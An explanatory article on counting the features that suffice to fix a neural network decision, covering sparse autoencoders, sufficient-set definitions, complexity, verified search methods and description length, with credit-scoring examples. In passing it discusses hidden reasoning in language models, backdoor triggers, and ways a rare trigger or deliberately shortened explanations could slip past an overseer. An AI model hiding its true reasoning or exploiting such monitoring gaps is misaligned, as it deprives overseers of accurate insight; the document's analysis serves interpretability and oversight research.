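# Counting how many concepts a model decision depends on, and whether the count is a useful safety signal

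## Why anyone would count the concepts behind a decision

A concept count is how many features are enough to fix one output of a neural network, whatever the remaining features do within a stated range. The idea comes from interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute. Large networks have too many parts for anyone to read through, but a person can check a short list of the features behind one decision. Some researchers also hope that an unusually short list is a sign that the model made the decision for bad reasons.

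Suppose a bank uses a network that takes forty facts about each loan applicant as input, and it rejects a woman who lives in a particular postcode. An analyst keeps her postcode fixed and varies the other thirty-nine facts, such as by giving her a higher income, no debts or twenty years in one job. The network rejects her every time, so the concept count of this decision is one.

Suppose a model refuses an application with forty inputs, and an analyst finds that the refusal depended on only one concept. An auditor or regulator learns that changing anything else on the form would not have helped the applicant, at least within the range the analyst tried, and that the forty inputs made the decision seem broader than it was. But she can't tell from the count whether the refusal was wrong, because the count would also be one if the model had refused for a good reason, such as the applicant being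 fourteen years old.

German law has tried two ways of dealing with this case. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, in the English text published by activeMind.legal, allowed credit scores to use address data only if they also used other data. This was in effect a rule about the number of inputs, and a weak one, because it covered what went into the score but not what decided any single refusal. The bank with forty inputs would have complied. On 20 November 2026, section 37a replaced section 31 with a rule about which data a score may use. Its wording, set out in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), bars address data from credit scores altogether, along with age, sex, name and bank account transactions.

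A US lender that turns someone down must disclose its principal reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if their link to creditworthiness is obscure (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). A lender using a traditional scorecard can get a short, accurate list of reasons from the scoring table. A neural network has no such table, so an analyst has to recover the list by experiment.

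### Features, ablation and circuits

A feature is any unit that an analyst can hold fixed or remove, such as an entry on a loan form, a word, a pixel, or something inside the network. A concept is a feature, or a group of features, that a person can name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "concept" more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information. They allow that networks may represent some concepts for which people have no words. A count of five concepts is of limited use to an overseer who can name only two of them.

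Each layer of the network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each entry is the value of one neuron. A single neuron often responds to several things that look unrelated to a human, so neurons correspond poorly to concepts. Researchers therefore also work with directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons' values that rise and fall with one concept.

A common tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of a dictionary $D$, so that $h \approx Dz$. With the directions kept at unit length, training minimises

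$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activity in $z$. The researcher picks $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. People then name a direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Many of those active features may not affect the word the model produces next, so the figure is not a count of the concepts behind a decision.

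To find out which features affect the decision, an analyst removes some and checks how the output changes. This is called ablation. The network still needs a value for each removed feature, so the analyst has to substitute zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from another input. In the loan example, zero isn't a valid postcode, and the average of all postcodes probably doesn't match a real place. Another applicant's postcode is real, but then the result depends on which applicant the analyst picks.

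A circuit is a subset of the network's internal parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces some behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences such as A B C A B. It consists of two connected attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, the later head finds the position with that trace and retrieves C as the prediction. Researchers have proposed many circuits for whole tasks by averaging over a large set of inputs. Counting the concepts behind a single decision requires a circuit for a single input, and the relevant parts may change from one input to the next.

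### Matching an output and describing how the model produced it

An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. Sorting these pictures by shape, by position or by counting white pixels would give the same answers. If a network sorted them by position, the explanation "it sorts by shape" would therefore still match every output. Detecting the error would require testing the network on new pictures or examining its internals.

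Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the original model computes, rather than just matching its output. Barez and colleagues list several ways an explanation can be unfaithful. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct the activations accurately using a computation the model does not use. A feature with a clear meaning may have no effect on the model's later computations. A circuit that is sufficient on the test examples may leave out redundant pathways. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether their features capture the model's computations.

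Redundancy is a particular problem for counting. Suppose the bank's network refuses anyone whose postcode is on a list, and also anyone whose income is below a threshold, and one applicant fails both tests. Her postcode or her income alone is enough for a refusal, so the count is one. A search that stops at the first answer might report only her income, and an overseer who reads that report would approve a network that also refuses people for where they live.

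A different count, the Sparse Explanation Value, would have detected it. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines this count as the number of factors that have to move to a reference value before the decision changes. For this applicant it is two, because repairing either fault alone leaves the other in place.

### Shortcuts, narrow heuristics and hidden reasoning

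A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, photographs of cows mostly show grass. Someone who learned the word "cow" from photographs alone could do quite well by looking for grass, but would fail to recognize a cow on a beach. A count would expose this shortcut only if a few patches of grass were enough to guarantee the answer "cow", however much the animal itself varied. The small count would then lead an overseer to those patches, but she would still have to recognize them as grass.

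A narrow heuristic uses something relevant and ignores the rest of the problem. A clerk who prices parcels by weight alone gets most of them right but misprices a light parcel the size of a wardrobe. This differs from identifying cows by the grass around them, because weight is relevant to the price. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same fault in image classifiers that use an animal's texture and ignore its shape. A low count on one ordinary parcel would not reveal the fault, because weight is enough to price that parcel correctly. A count that stays at one for bulky parcels would reveal it. The overseer therefore needs counts over a range of inputs and some idea of how many facts each input calls for.

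Hidden reasoning is computation that affects a model's decision but does not appear in its stated reasons. A pupil does something similar when they copy an answer from the back of the book and then write out a page of working. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines a closely related behavior in language models, called "shortcut reasoning". The model receives a question with a hint and writes out plausible steps. The steps count as shortcut reasoning if the model's answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. This definition is clear, but it misses cases where the model relies on the hint but could have solved the problem without it.

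To be useful, a concept count would have to support a comparison between the features a decision depends on and the reasons the model gives. A feature missing from the stated reasons is evidence that the explanation is incomplete. The total alone could mislead in either direction, because a model may list six reasoning steps when only one cue affected its decision, or give a single reason when six features did.

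### What a low or a high count might mean

A low count could be a warning sign because of how networks learn. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that networks in ordinary training tend to pick up a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant pattern. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes misleading cues as typically using low-complexity circuits, which take up most of the training signal. If this is right, decisions that rest on unusually few features are the ones to inspect. The extreme case would be a backdoor, where a planted trigger alone forces an output chosen by an attacker.

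Both works also give reasons for doubt. According to the survey, networks sometimes learn a misleading cue even when it is no easier to learn than the features that matter; the cue may only need to be less noisy. Some misleading cues are also complicated. The number of tokens in a logic problem is a simple cue, but the shape of the graph formed by the problem's rules can also correlate with the answer, and a network can recover that shape only by combining many parts of the input. A shortcut based on such a cue could easily have a high count.

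High counts might also be a cause for concern. A network that has memorised its examples may need many details of an input to distinguish it from similar ones, whereas a network that has learned the rule would need two or three. According to the survey, very large networks may memorise the training samples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. If so, the same faulty network could have low counts where its shortcut applies and high counts where it doesn't. Hidden reasoning might also raise the count, since a model with an undisclosed consideration has to compute it as well as the ordinary answer. This is conjecture, but a list of 300 features is clearly too long to serve its purpose.

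The count may also reflect the measuring method more than the model. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) describes a 21-year-old with three years of credit history whose application is refused but would be approved with fifteen years of history. Only one feature has to change, so the count is one, but the change implies that he had credit at age six. With a more believable reference value of five years, changing that feature alone might not be enough to reverse the decision. The count would then rise, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

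Lenders face the same problem. The CFPB commentary lets them identify the principal reasons by comparing an applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If those who barely passed average 14 and 18, her principal reason is length of residence. If all applicants average 22 and 19, it is income. Inside a network, the units being counted are also unsettled. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed.

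A count that depends on the method could still be useful if suspicious decisions kept their place in the ranking when the analyst changed the unit or the form of ablation. Switching from metres to feet, for example, changes every height but not who is tallest. The stars and moons example suggests that rankings of decisions will not always stay the same. Sorting by shape and sorting by position each depend on one named concept. If the unit is pixels, a few white dots in the right corner would be enough to identify the position, while identifying the shape would probably take enough of the outline to tell a point from a curve.

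A plainer objection is that many sound decisions need only one fact. The CFPB commentary recognises "automatic denial" for a single factor, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant's being a minor, and requires only that the lender disclose it. Sun and colleagues' own example of a value of one is an applicant for a large loan who has no credit history, which is a good reason to refuse. A defender of counting can answer that a count should raise concern only when it falls below what the task requires. That seems right, but setting the required number takes knowledge of lending. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) holds that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes domain expertise. The fourteen-year-old and the woman with the wrong postcode both have a count of one. Telling the two refusals apart takes someone who knows that lenders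 may turn away minors and why a postcode is a bad reason to refuse a loan, though the count can give that person a short list of concepts to judge.

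## Smallest sufficient sets: definitions and computation

The analyst who varied thirty-nine facts on the loan form saw a rejection every time, but she can only have tried some of the possible combinations, and another might have led to an approval. The formal definition of a sufficient set rules this out by requiring the decision to hold for every combination.

Let the input $x$ have $n$ features, let $f(x)$ be the decision, and let $S$ be some of the features. The set $S$ is sufficient if

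$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

In this version the features outside $S$ may take any value. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) also gives a bounded version, which considers only inputs $z$ within a radius $\epsilon$ of the original input $x$, $\lVert z - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$. With the usual choice of $p = \infty$, each free feature may move by at most $\epsilon$ from its original value.

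The unbounded version gives the stronger guarantee, but it covers inputs that could never occur, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in one job. If the network approves that impossible applicant, the set has to grow to exclude her. The bounded version avoids most such inputs but guarantees much less. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a "free" pixel can only become very slightly lighter or darker. A bounded sufficient set of 150 pixels therefore doesn't mean that the network could recognise the picture with the other pixels erased.

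The count also depends heavily on the radius. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) searched for sufficient sets in a network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The average set had 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 and 219 at a radius of 0.012. If the radius is so small that no allowed change affects the decision, the empty set is sufficient and the count is zero.

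The whole input is always sufficient, so sufficiency is informative only if the set must also be small. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one member makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient set has fewer members. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger than the minimum.

### Removing features one at a time

Most methods for neural networks look for a minimal set, using a procedure that starts from the whole input and tries to throw features away:

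1. Put all $n$ features in $S$.
2. Take the next feature in some chosen order and ask a verifier whether $S$ would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, drop the feature for good. If not, keep it for good.
4. Stop when every feature has had its turn.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed input changes the decision. If the proof fails, the verifier may produce a counterexample, which is an allowed input that changes the decision. Running the network on a million random inputs cannot replace a verifier, because the sample could miss an input that changes the decision.

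The search needs only one pass through the features, with $n$ calls to the verifier. Fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to check, so adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. A feature that could not be dropped when $S$ was larger therefore cannot be dropped later, when $S$ is smaller. The resulting set is minimal, but it may not be a minimum set, as a small example shows.

### Four counts for one decision

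Suppose a bank refuses an applicant if her postcode is on a list ($x_1$), or if she has both a low income ($x_2$) and large debts ($x_3$). Writing 1 for "true" and for "refuse", the rule is

$$f = x_1 \text{ OR } (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3).$$

An applicant for whom all three are true has the input $(1,1,1)$, and the bank refuses her.

Holding $x_1$ at 1 guarantees the refusal whatever the values of the other two, so $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient. Holding only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ at 1 is not enough, because $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ both give approvals. Holding both at 1 guarantees a refusal. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, and the minimum set is $\{x_1\}$.

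Changing one feature at a time gives the inputs $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. All three still lead to a refusal, so no single feature is necessary. To get an approval, the applicant would have to change her postcode and also either her income or her debts.

| Question about the refusal | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many features are in every sufficient set? | 0 |
| How many features are in the smallest sufficient set? | 1 |
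| How many features must change to reverse it? | 2 |
| How many features are in at least one minimal set? | 3 |

Each of these is a reasonable reading of "how many features does the decision depend on?" The concept count is the answer in the second row. As with the applicant who failed two separate tests, a count of one leaves out a second reason for refusing her. If the bank stopped using postcodes, it would still refuse her for her income and debts.

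The remove-and-verify search can also hide the postcode. If it tries to remove $x_1$ first, it succeeds, because $\{x_2, x_3\}$ is sufficient. It then can't remove $x_2$ or $x_3$, so it returns income and debts, with a proof that the set is sufficient and minimal. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with $x_1$ end this way and the other four end with $\{x_1\}$, because dropping a member of one ground leaves only the other for the search to return.

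Researchers try to avoid this by testing the least influential features first. On the digit network, Bassan and colleagues got an average set of 153 pixels when they ordered the pixels by sensitivity, and 231 when they used the order in which the pixels appear in the image. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, and the search is meant to find that out.

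An overseer can partly check for hidden grounds by finding the fewest features that must change to reverse a decision. Refaeli and colleagues note that changing a set of features can reverse a decision exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. The changed features must therefore include at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. If there were only one such set, changing a single well-chosen member would be enough. So when a reversal takes two or more changes, the decision must have more than one minimal sufficient set, and the overseer should ask for the others. A decision that one change can reverse may still have several minimal sufficient sets, because they can all share the changed feature.

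### Counting changes to or from a reference point

The Sparse Explanation Value considers one alternative value for each feature instead of every possible value. The analyst picks a reference point, such as a typical applicant whom the model approves, and each feature can take either the applicant's value or the reference value. With $p$ features there are $2^p$ combinations. A search tries all single changes, then all pairs, and so on until the decision changes.

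Sun and colleagues define two counts. SEV⁻ is how many of the applicant's values must move to the reference to reverse a refusal. SEV⁺ starts from the reference and is how many of the applicant's values it must take on before the model refuses. In their example, the reference is someone with a mortgage and a bachelor's degree who wants to borrow between \$5,000 and \$10,000. The applicant rents, left education after high school and wants more than \$10,000. Giving the reference person the larger loan is enough for the model to call her high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Starting from the applicant, no single change reverses the refusal but two do, so SEV⁻ is 2. These are the same two numbers as in the postcode example, again because there are two grounds for refusal, here the large loan and the combination of renting and less education.

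SEV⁺ is usually much faster to compute than a sufficient set, often taking only milliseconds, but an SEV⁺ of 1 is a weaker finding than a sufficient set of size one. It shows that the decision stays the same when the other features take their reference values, but not whether it would change at other values.

Low values are common. On a German credit dataset, Sun and colleagues trained four standard types of model, most of which used up to 20 features. The average SEV⁺ was between 1.00 and 1.10, and the average SEV⁻ between 1.29 and 1.74. An alarm triggered by a value of one would go off for most of these refusals. The value is also easy to change deliberately. The same researchers added a penalty during training that brought SEV⁺ down to 1 for every positive prediction on an income dataset, with a negligible loss of accuracy. A developer who knew that an auditor rewarded short explanations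 could do the same, so the count is weak evidence when the developer benefits from a low count.

A variant of the basic count is more useful to an overseer. It holds certain features fixed and tests whether changing the others can still reverse the decision. Sun and colleagues tried it on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with age and sex held fixed. For 34% of the people whom a linear model predicted to reoffend, age and sex were enough to keep the prediction in place even after every other feature was moved to a reference value typical of people predicted not to reoffend. The small set matters here because it consists of age and sex. The researchers had intended the restriction to produce advice people could act on, and they warn that leaving features out of explanations can obscure a model's biases.

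### Scoring sufficiency and necessity together

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues deal with hidden grounds by giving each condition two scores. The probability of sufficiency is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the outcome. The probability of necessity is the share of inputs with the outcome that meet the condition. They compare these scores, respectively, to a rule's precision and recall.

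In the postcode example, suppose all eight inputs are equally likely and five of them lead to a refusal. The condition "postcode on the list" holds for four inputs, all of them refusals, so its sufficiency is 4/4 and its necessity is 4/5. The remaining refusal is the applicant whom the bank refuses for her income and debts alone. The condition "low income and large debts" has a sufficiency of 2/2 and a necessity of 2/5. Together, the two conditions cover all five refusals.

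Their algorithm, LENS, lists every minimal condition whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, then reports what share of the outcomes the whole list covers. This would be more useful to an overseer than a single count, because low coverage shows that the list leaves something out. An image with 784 pixels is far too large for LENS, though, because the algorithm examines the possible conditions exhaustively, which Watson and colleagues show is feasible only with a moderate number of features.

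In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) also find that sufficiency or necessity alone can miss features that matter to a model, and they propose a measure of importance that covers the range between them. Both failures occur in the postcode example, where the minimum sufficient set omits income and debts, and the list of necessary features is empty because no single feature is necessary.

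### Why the minimum is hard to find

An application with forty facts has about 1.1 trillion subsets, which is too many to test. Many problems with huge numbers of candidates are still manageable because a guess is easy to check. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, however long it took to solve. Problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check form the class NP.

Finding a minimum sufficient set amounts to asking whether some set of at most $B$ features keeps the decision the same for all allowed values of the other features. Even checking a guessed set against every completion is NP-hard for a neural network. Problems of the form "there exists ... such that for all ..." belong to a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, one level above NP. Finding a minimum sufficient set for a general neural network is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in that class. Refaeli and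 colleagues explain that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the worst case requires exponentially many calls to a verifier.

The difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient set depends on the kind of model. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) summarises earlier results that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for neural networks, NP-hard for decision trees and solvable in polynomial time for linear models. These are worst-case results, so some networks may be much easier, but an analyst has no guarantee that hers is one of them.

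The counts that researchers report for ordinary networks are therefore usually sizes of minimal sets. The size of a verified set can be larger than the minimum but not smaller. If a search finds a verified set of 300 features, for example, a better search might have found one of three. Someone looking for suspiciously small counts can trust a verified small count as a count, but a large one may only mean that the search was poor.

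### How far verified searches scale

Each call to a verifier takes a lot of computation, so recent methods try to make the calls faster or fewer. Bassan and colleagues make them faster by merging neurons that behave alike. The resulting smaller network outputs ranges instead of single numbers, and these ranges always contain the original network's outputs. If the range for the winning class stays above the ranges for all other classes, the decision is also safe in the original network.

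If the small network doesn't show whether a feature can be removed, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes there too, the feature stays in the set. Otherwise, the counterexample came from merging neurons, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with a network a tenth of the original size and adds another tenth each time. If it runs to the end, it finds the same set as an ordinary search that tests features in the same order.

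The new method took an average of 122 seconds per image on the digit network, compared with 208 seconds for the ordinary search. On a network that classifies traffic signs, it took 10,235 seconds per image, or nearly three hours, compared with six and a half hours. When the researchers stopped both methods after 100 seconds, the new method had reduced the average digit to 204 pixels and the ordinary search to 409. So a count can be twice as high because the analyst had less computing time.

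FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, reduces the number of calls by freeing many pixels at once. It must account for their combined effect, because two features can each be safe to free alone but not together. In the postcode example, freeing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves the refusal in place, but freeing both allows an approval. FAME computes a bound on how far each pixel could move the output towards another class, and frees pixels as long as the total of their bounds is too small to change the decision. It then recomputes the bounds, which are tighter because fewer pixels are still to be decided, and repeats.

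The bounds are cautious, so FAME may keep pixels that an exact verifier would free. An optional last step passes the result to VeriX+, an earlier exact method. Its developers also tested whether explanation size can signal errors and unfamiliar inputs. The figures below are the average number of features in the set and the average time taken, with a radius of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

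| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and found smaller sets on three. On the fourth, the fully connected traffic-sign network, its sets were about 20 features larger, even after the exact last step. Both methods aim for minimal sets there, so the gap is an example of the order problem in a real network. The averages exclude images for which the network was robust within the radius, where the count would be zero.

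These networks are tiny, and the fully connected digit network has just two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small residual network, a deeper design with two blocks, on photographs of 1,024 pixels, where the exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image on a high-end graphics processor and left, on average, more than half the pixels fixed. A set that large is a valid certificate, but it is too big for a reader to learn much from.

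Computing these sets is much less feasible for language models. Refaeli and colleagues state that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. Bassan and colleagues ran their method on a small text classifier for medical safety and found sets averaging 6.67 features in under a second. But they allowed changes to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence, so these features were not words.

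Sampling is faster, but it gives up the one-sided error that makes a verified count useful. Bassan and colleagues tested sets from two sampling methods, Anchors and sufficient input subsets, against their own definition of sufficiency. On each of three image datasets, at most 25% of either method's sets were sufficient, and for one method on one dataset, 0% were. Neither method guarantees sufficiency over every allowed change, so these results don't show that the methods failed by their own standards, but a small set from a sampling method may be small because it is incomplete.

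### What additive models make easy

Another approach is to use a kind of network for which the minimum is easy to find. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i).$$

The model answers "yes" if $F(x)$ is at least zero. Each $f_i$ can be any curve, but no feature can alter the effect of another. Freeing feature $i$ can therefore lower $F(x)$ by at most a fixed amount, the largest drop in $f_i$ within the allowed range. A set is sufficient exactly when the largest drops of all the free features add up to no more than the margin $F(x)$. Freeing features in order from the smallest drop to the largest, until the next drop would exceed the remaining margin, frees as many as possible, because swapping a freed feature for one with a larger drop would only use more of the margin.

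The postcode rule fits this form if $x_1$ scores two points, $x_2$ and $x_3$ score one point each, and the bank refuses anyone with at least two points. The applicant has four, so she can lose two and still be refused. If we free the features with the smallest drops first, we free $x_2$ and $x_3$ and are left with $\{x_1\}$, the minimum set. If we start with the largest drop, we can free only $x_1$ and are left with $\{x_2, x_3\}$. Additivity makes the minimum easy to find, but the count of one still omits income and debts, which together are also sufficient for refusal.

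When neural networks replace the points, the drops are not known exactly. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to narrow down each drop until they can put the features in order. This is relatively fast because each component has a single input and the components can be processed in parallel. They then find the cut-off by binary search, so the number of calls to the full model grows only logarithmically with $n$. Even in the worst case, when some drops are almost equal, the total number of calls grows linearly with the size of the model.

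In these results, a minimal set can be much larger than the minimum. On a breast cancer dataset, the minimum sets had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds to find. The remove-and-verify search took over ten minutes and returned sets of about 16, whether it went through the features in their listed order or by sensitivity. All of those larger sets were sufficient, and an overseer could not have told from the sets alone that they were four times too large. On a credit dataset, ordering by sensitivity gave sets of 3.82 features, close to the minimum of 3.76. The minimum search was slower only on a home-equity loan dataset, where it took 318 seconds against 146 for the search in listed order, but it found sets of 5.6 features instead of 15.6.

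Bassan and colleagues also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per feature. This made the search much faster and the sets smaller, but on the credit data only 31% of the sets were sufficient, and on the home-equity data only 25%. The samples had missed narrow dips in some of the curves.

Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the $\Sigma_2^P$-hardness returns if each component may depend on a few features together, even when the number of features per component stays below a fixed limit. The hardness comes from components that share features, since freeing a shared feature affects several components at once.

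They offer two ways around this. If the interactions fall into small groups with no features in common, each group behaves like one feature of an additive model, so the minimum set is again feasible to compute. On the German credit data, minimum sets under this restriction contained 31% of the features on average, compared with 55% for the better of two remove-and-verify searches.

The alternative is a stricter kind of sufficiency, which assumes the worst value of a free feature separately for each component, even if those values contradict each other. Suppose $x_2$ appears in two components, which contribute −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so $x_2$ is safe to free. The stricter test uses −2 for both components, gets a total of −4 and keeps $x_2$ in the set. Sets that pass the stricter test are always sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary.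 On COMPAS, they averaged 51% of the features, compared with 40% for one of the ordinary searches.

For a network that is not additive, Refaeli and colleagues suggest detecting its main interactions, training a new model with only those interactions, and explaining the new model. They report that it is nearly as accurate as the original. But two equally accurate models can base individual decisions on different inputs, so the certified count would apply only to the new model. If the original refused someone because of her postcode, the proof about the new model would not show it.

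### Sufficient with high probability

Tolerating exceptions can also make the sets smaller. A set is $\delta$-sufficient if the decision stays the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features take random values. When $\delta = 1$, this is the same as ordinary sufficiency, at least for features with finitely many values.

Requiring a high probability instead of a guarantee can greatly reduce the count. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first adds 1,000 points, each of the others adds one, and the model says "yes" at 1,250 points or more. For an input with every feature present, a guarantee requires the first feature and 250 others, so the count is 251. If we fix only the first feature and set each of the other 999 by a coin toss, those 999 add about 500 points on average. The chance that they add fewer than 250 is below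 one in a million, so the count is 1 at $\delta = 0.999999$.

Most people would find the smaller answer more helpful, and it shows that one feature dominates. But the count now depends heavily on the threshold $\delta$. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that a slight change in $\delta$ can multiply the size of the smallest set by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. The count also depends on the assumption that features vary independently and evenly, which real applicants' incomes and debts do not.

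A loose threshold can produce odd explanations too. In the postcode example, holding only $x_2$ fixed leaves four equally likely inputs, three of which lead to refusal. At $\delta = 0.75$, low income therefore counts as an explanation by itself, although it doesn't guarantee a refusal and changing it would not prevent one.

Allowing exceptions doesn't make the search easier in general either. For neural networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set close in size to the smallest $\delta$-sufficient set, unless P equals NP. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that picks a random value near the user's $\delta$ and finds the smallest set for that value, with a small chance of error. They argue that a bank customer who wants an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants won't mind if it holds for 94.9997%.

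Ignoring rare exceptions is reasonable for a customer, but an auditor may care most about them. Suppose a network accepts only applicants whose answers to twenty yes-or-no questions match a secret pattern. Random answers match the pattern less than once in a million times, so for any refused applicant the empty set is 0.999999-sufficient and the count is zero. An exact search would return one feature, an answer that breaks the pattern, giving the auditor a first clue that the pattern exists.

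## Measuring an explanation in bits instead of counting its parts

A concept count gives every feature the same weight, although some features take much more information to name than others. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one item out of $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. Naming one of the forty facts on a loan form therefore takes about 5.3 bits, while naming one of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet takes about 25 bits.

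Naming $k$ entries from a dictionary of $N$ therefore takes about $k \log_2 N$ bits. Twenty features from a dictionary of $2^{14}$ entries (16,384) take $20 \times 14 = 280$ bits. Fifteen features from a dictionary of $2^{20}$ entries (about a million) take $15 \times 20 = 300$ bits, so the explanation with fewer features is longer. The formula also includes bits for the order of the features, which is unnecessary. Without them, the totals are about 219 and 260 bits, so the gap is wider.

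### Charging for the rule and its exceptions

According to the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that minimizes the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to state whatever it leaves out.

A clerk has to send a colleague the decisions on 1,024 loan applications. The colleague already has the applications, so sending "approve" or "refuse" for each one takes 1,024 bits. The clerk could instead send a rule that takes 30 bits to state but gets 12 decisions wrong. Identifying each mistake takes 10 bits, enough to pick one application out of 1,024, so the total is 150 bits. A more detailed rule takes 90 bits and gets two decisions wrong, for a total of 110. A rule that gets every decision right takes 400. The minimum description length principle selects the 90-bit rule because its total is the smallest.

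A count is a crude version of this sum, because it gives every feature the same weight and ignores errors. Measuring in bits is no improvement within one dictionary where every name takes 14 bits, because description length then ranks decisions exactly as a count would. The two measures differ when an analyst compares dictionaries, adds bits for errors, or gives common features shorter names.

Morse code gives common letters short codes, such as a single dot for E. The most efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a feature that appears with probability $p$. A feature present in half of all inputs takes 1 bit to describe when it appears, and a feature present in one input in a million takes about 20. Two decisions that each depend on one feature can therefore have descriptions of very different lengths. A planted backdoor trigger might give a decision the lowest possible count, but because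 the trigger is rare, its description would be unusually long for a single feature, and an overseer who flagged only short descriptions could miss it.

### Sparse autoencoders chosen for description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. They treat an autoencoder as a way to send a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then, for each token, the active features and their strengths. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

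$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

One autoencoder for the small language model GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Describing which features are active and how strongly, with 7 bits for each strength, takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active for each text, so no dictionary could give a lower count. But GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so naming the right entry would take $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits. Adding 7 bits for the feature's strength brings the total to 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which equals 1,999 times 7 rather than 1,999 plus 7.) By either figure, the description with one feature is longer than the description with 65.

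These figures leave out the information the autoencoder loses and the size of its decoder. The autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, and the 1,405 bits don't include the rest, while the two alternatives lose nothing. Omitting the decoder is reasonable for someone sending millions of tokens, because its size doesn't grow with the number of tokens. It is less reasonable for an overseer explaining a single decision, because her 65-feature explanation relies on a decoder of about 19 million numbers.

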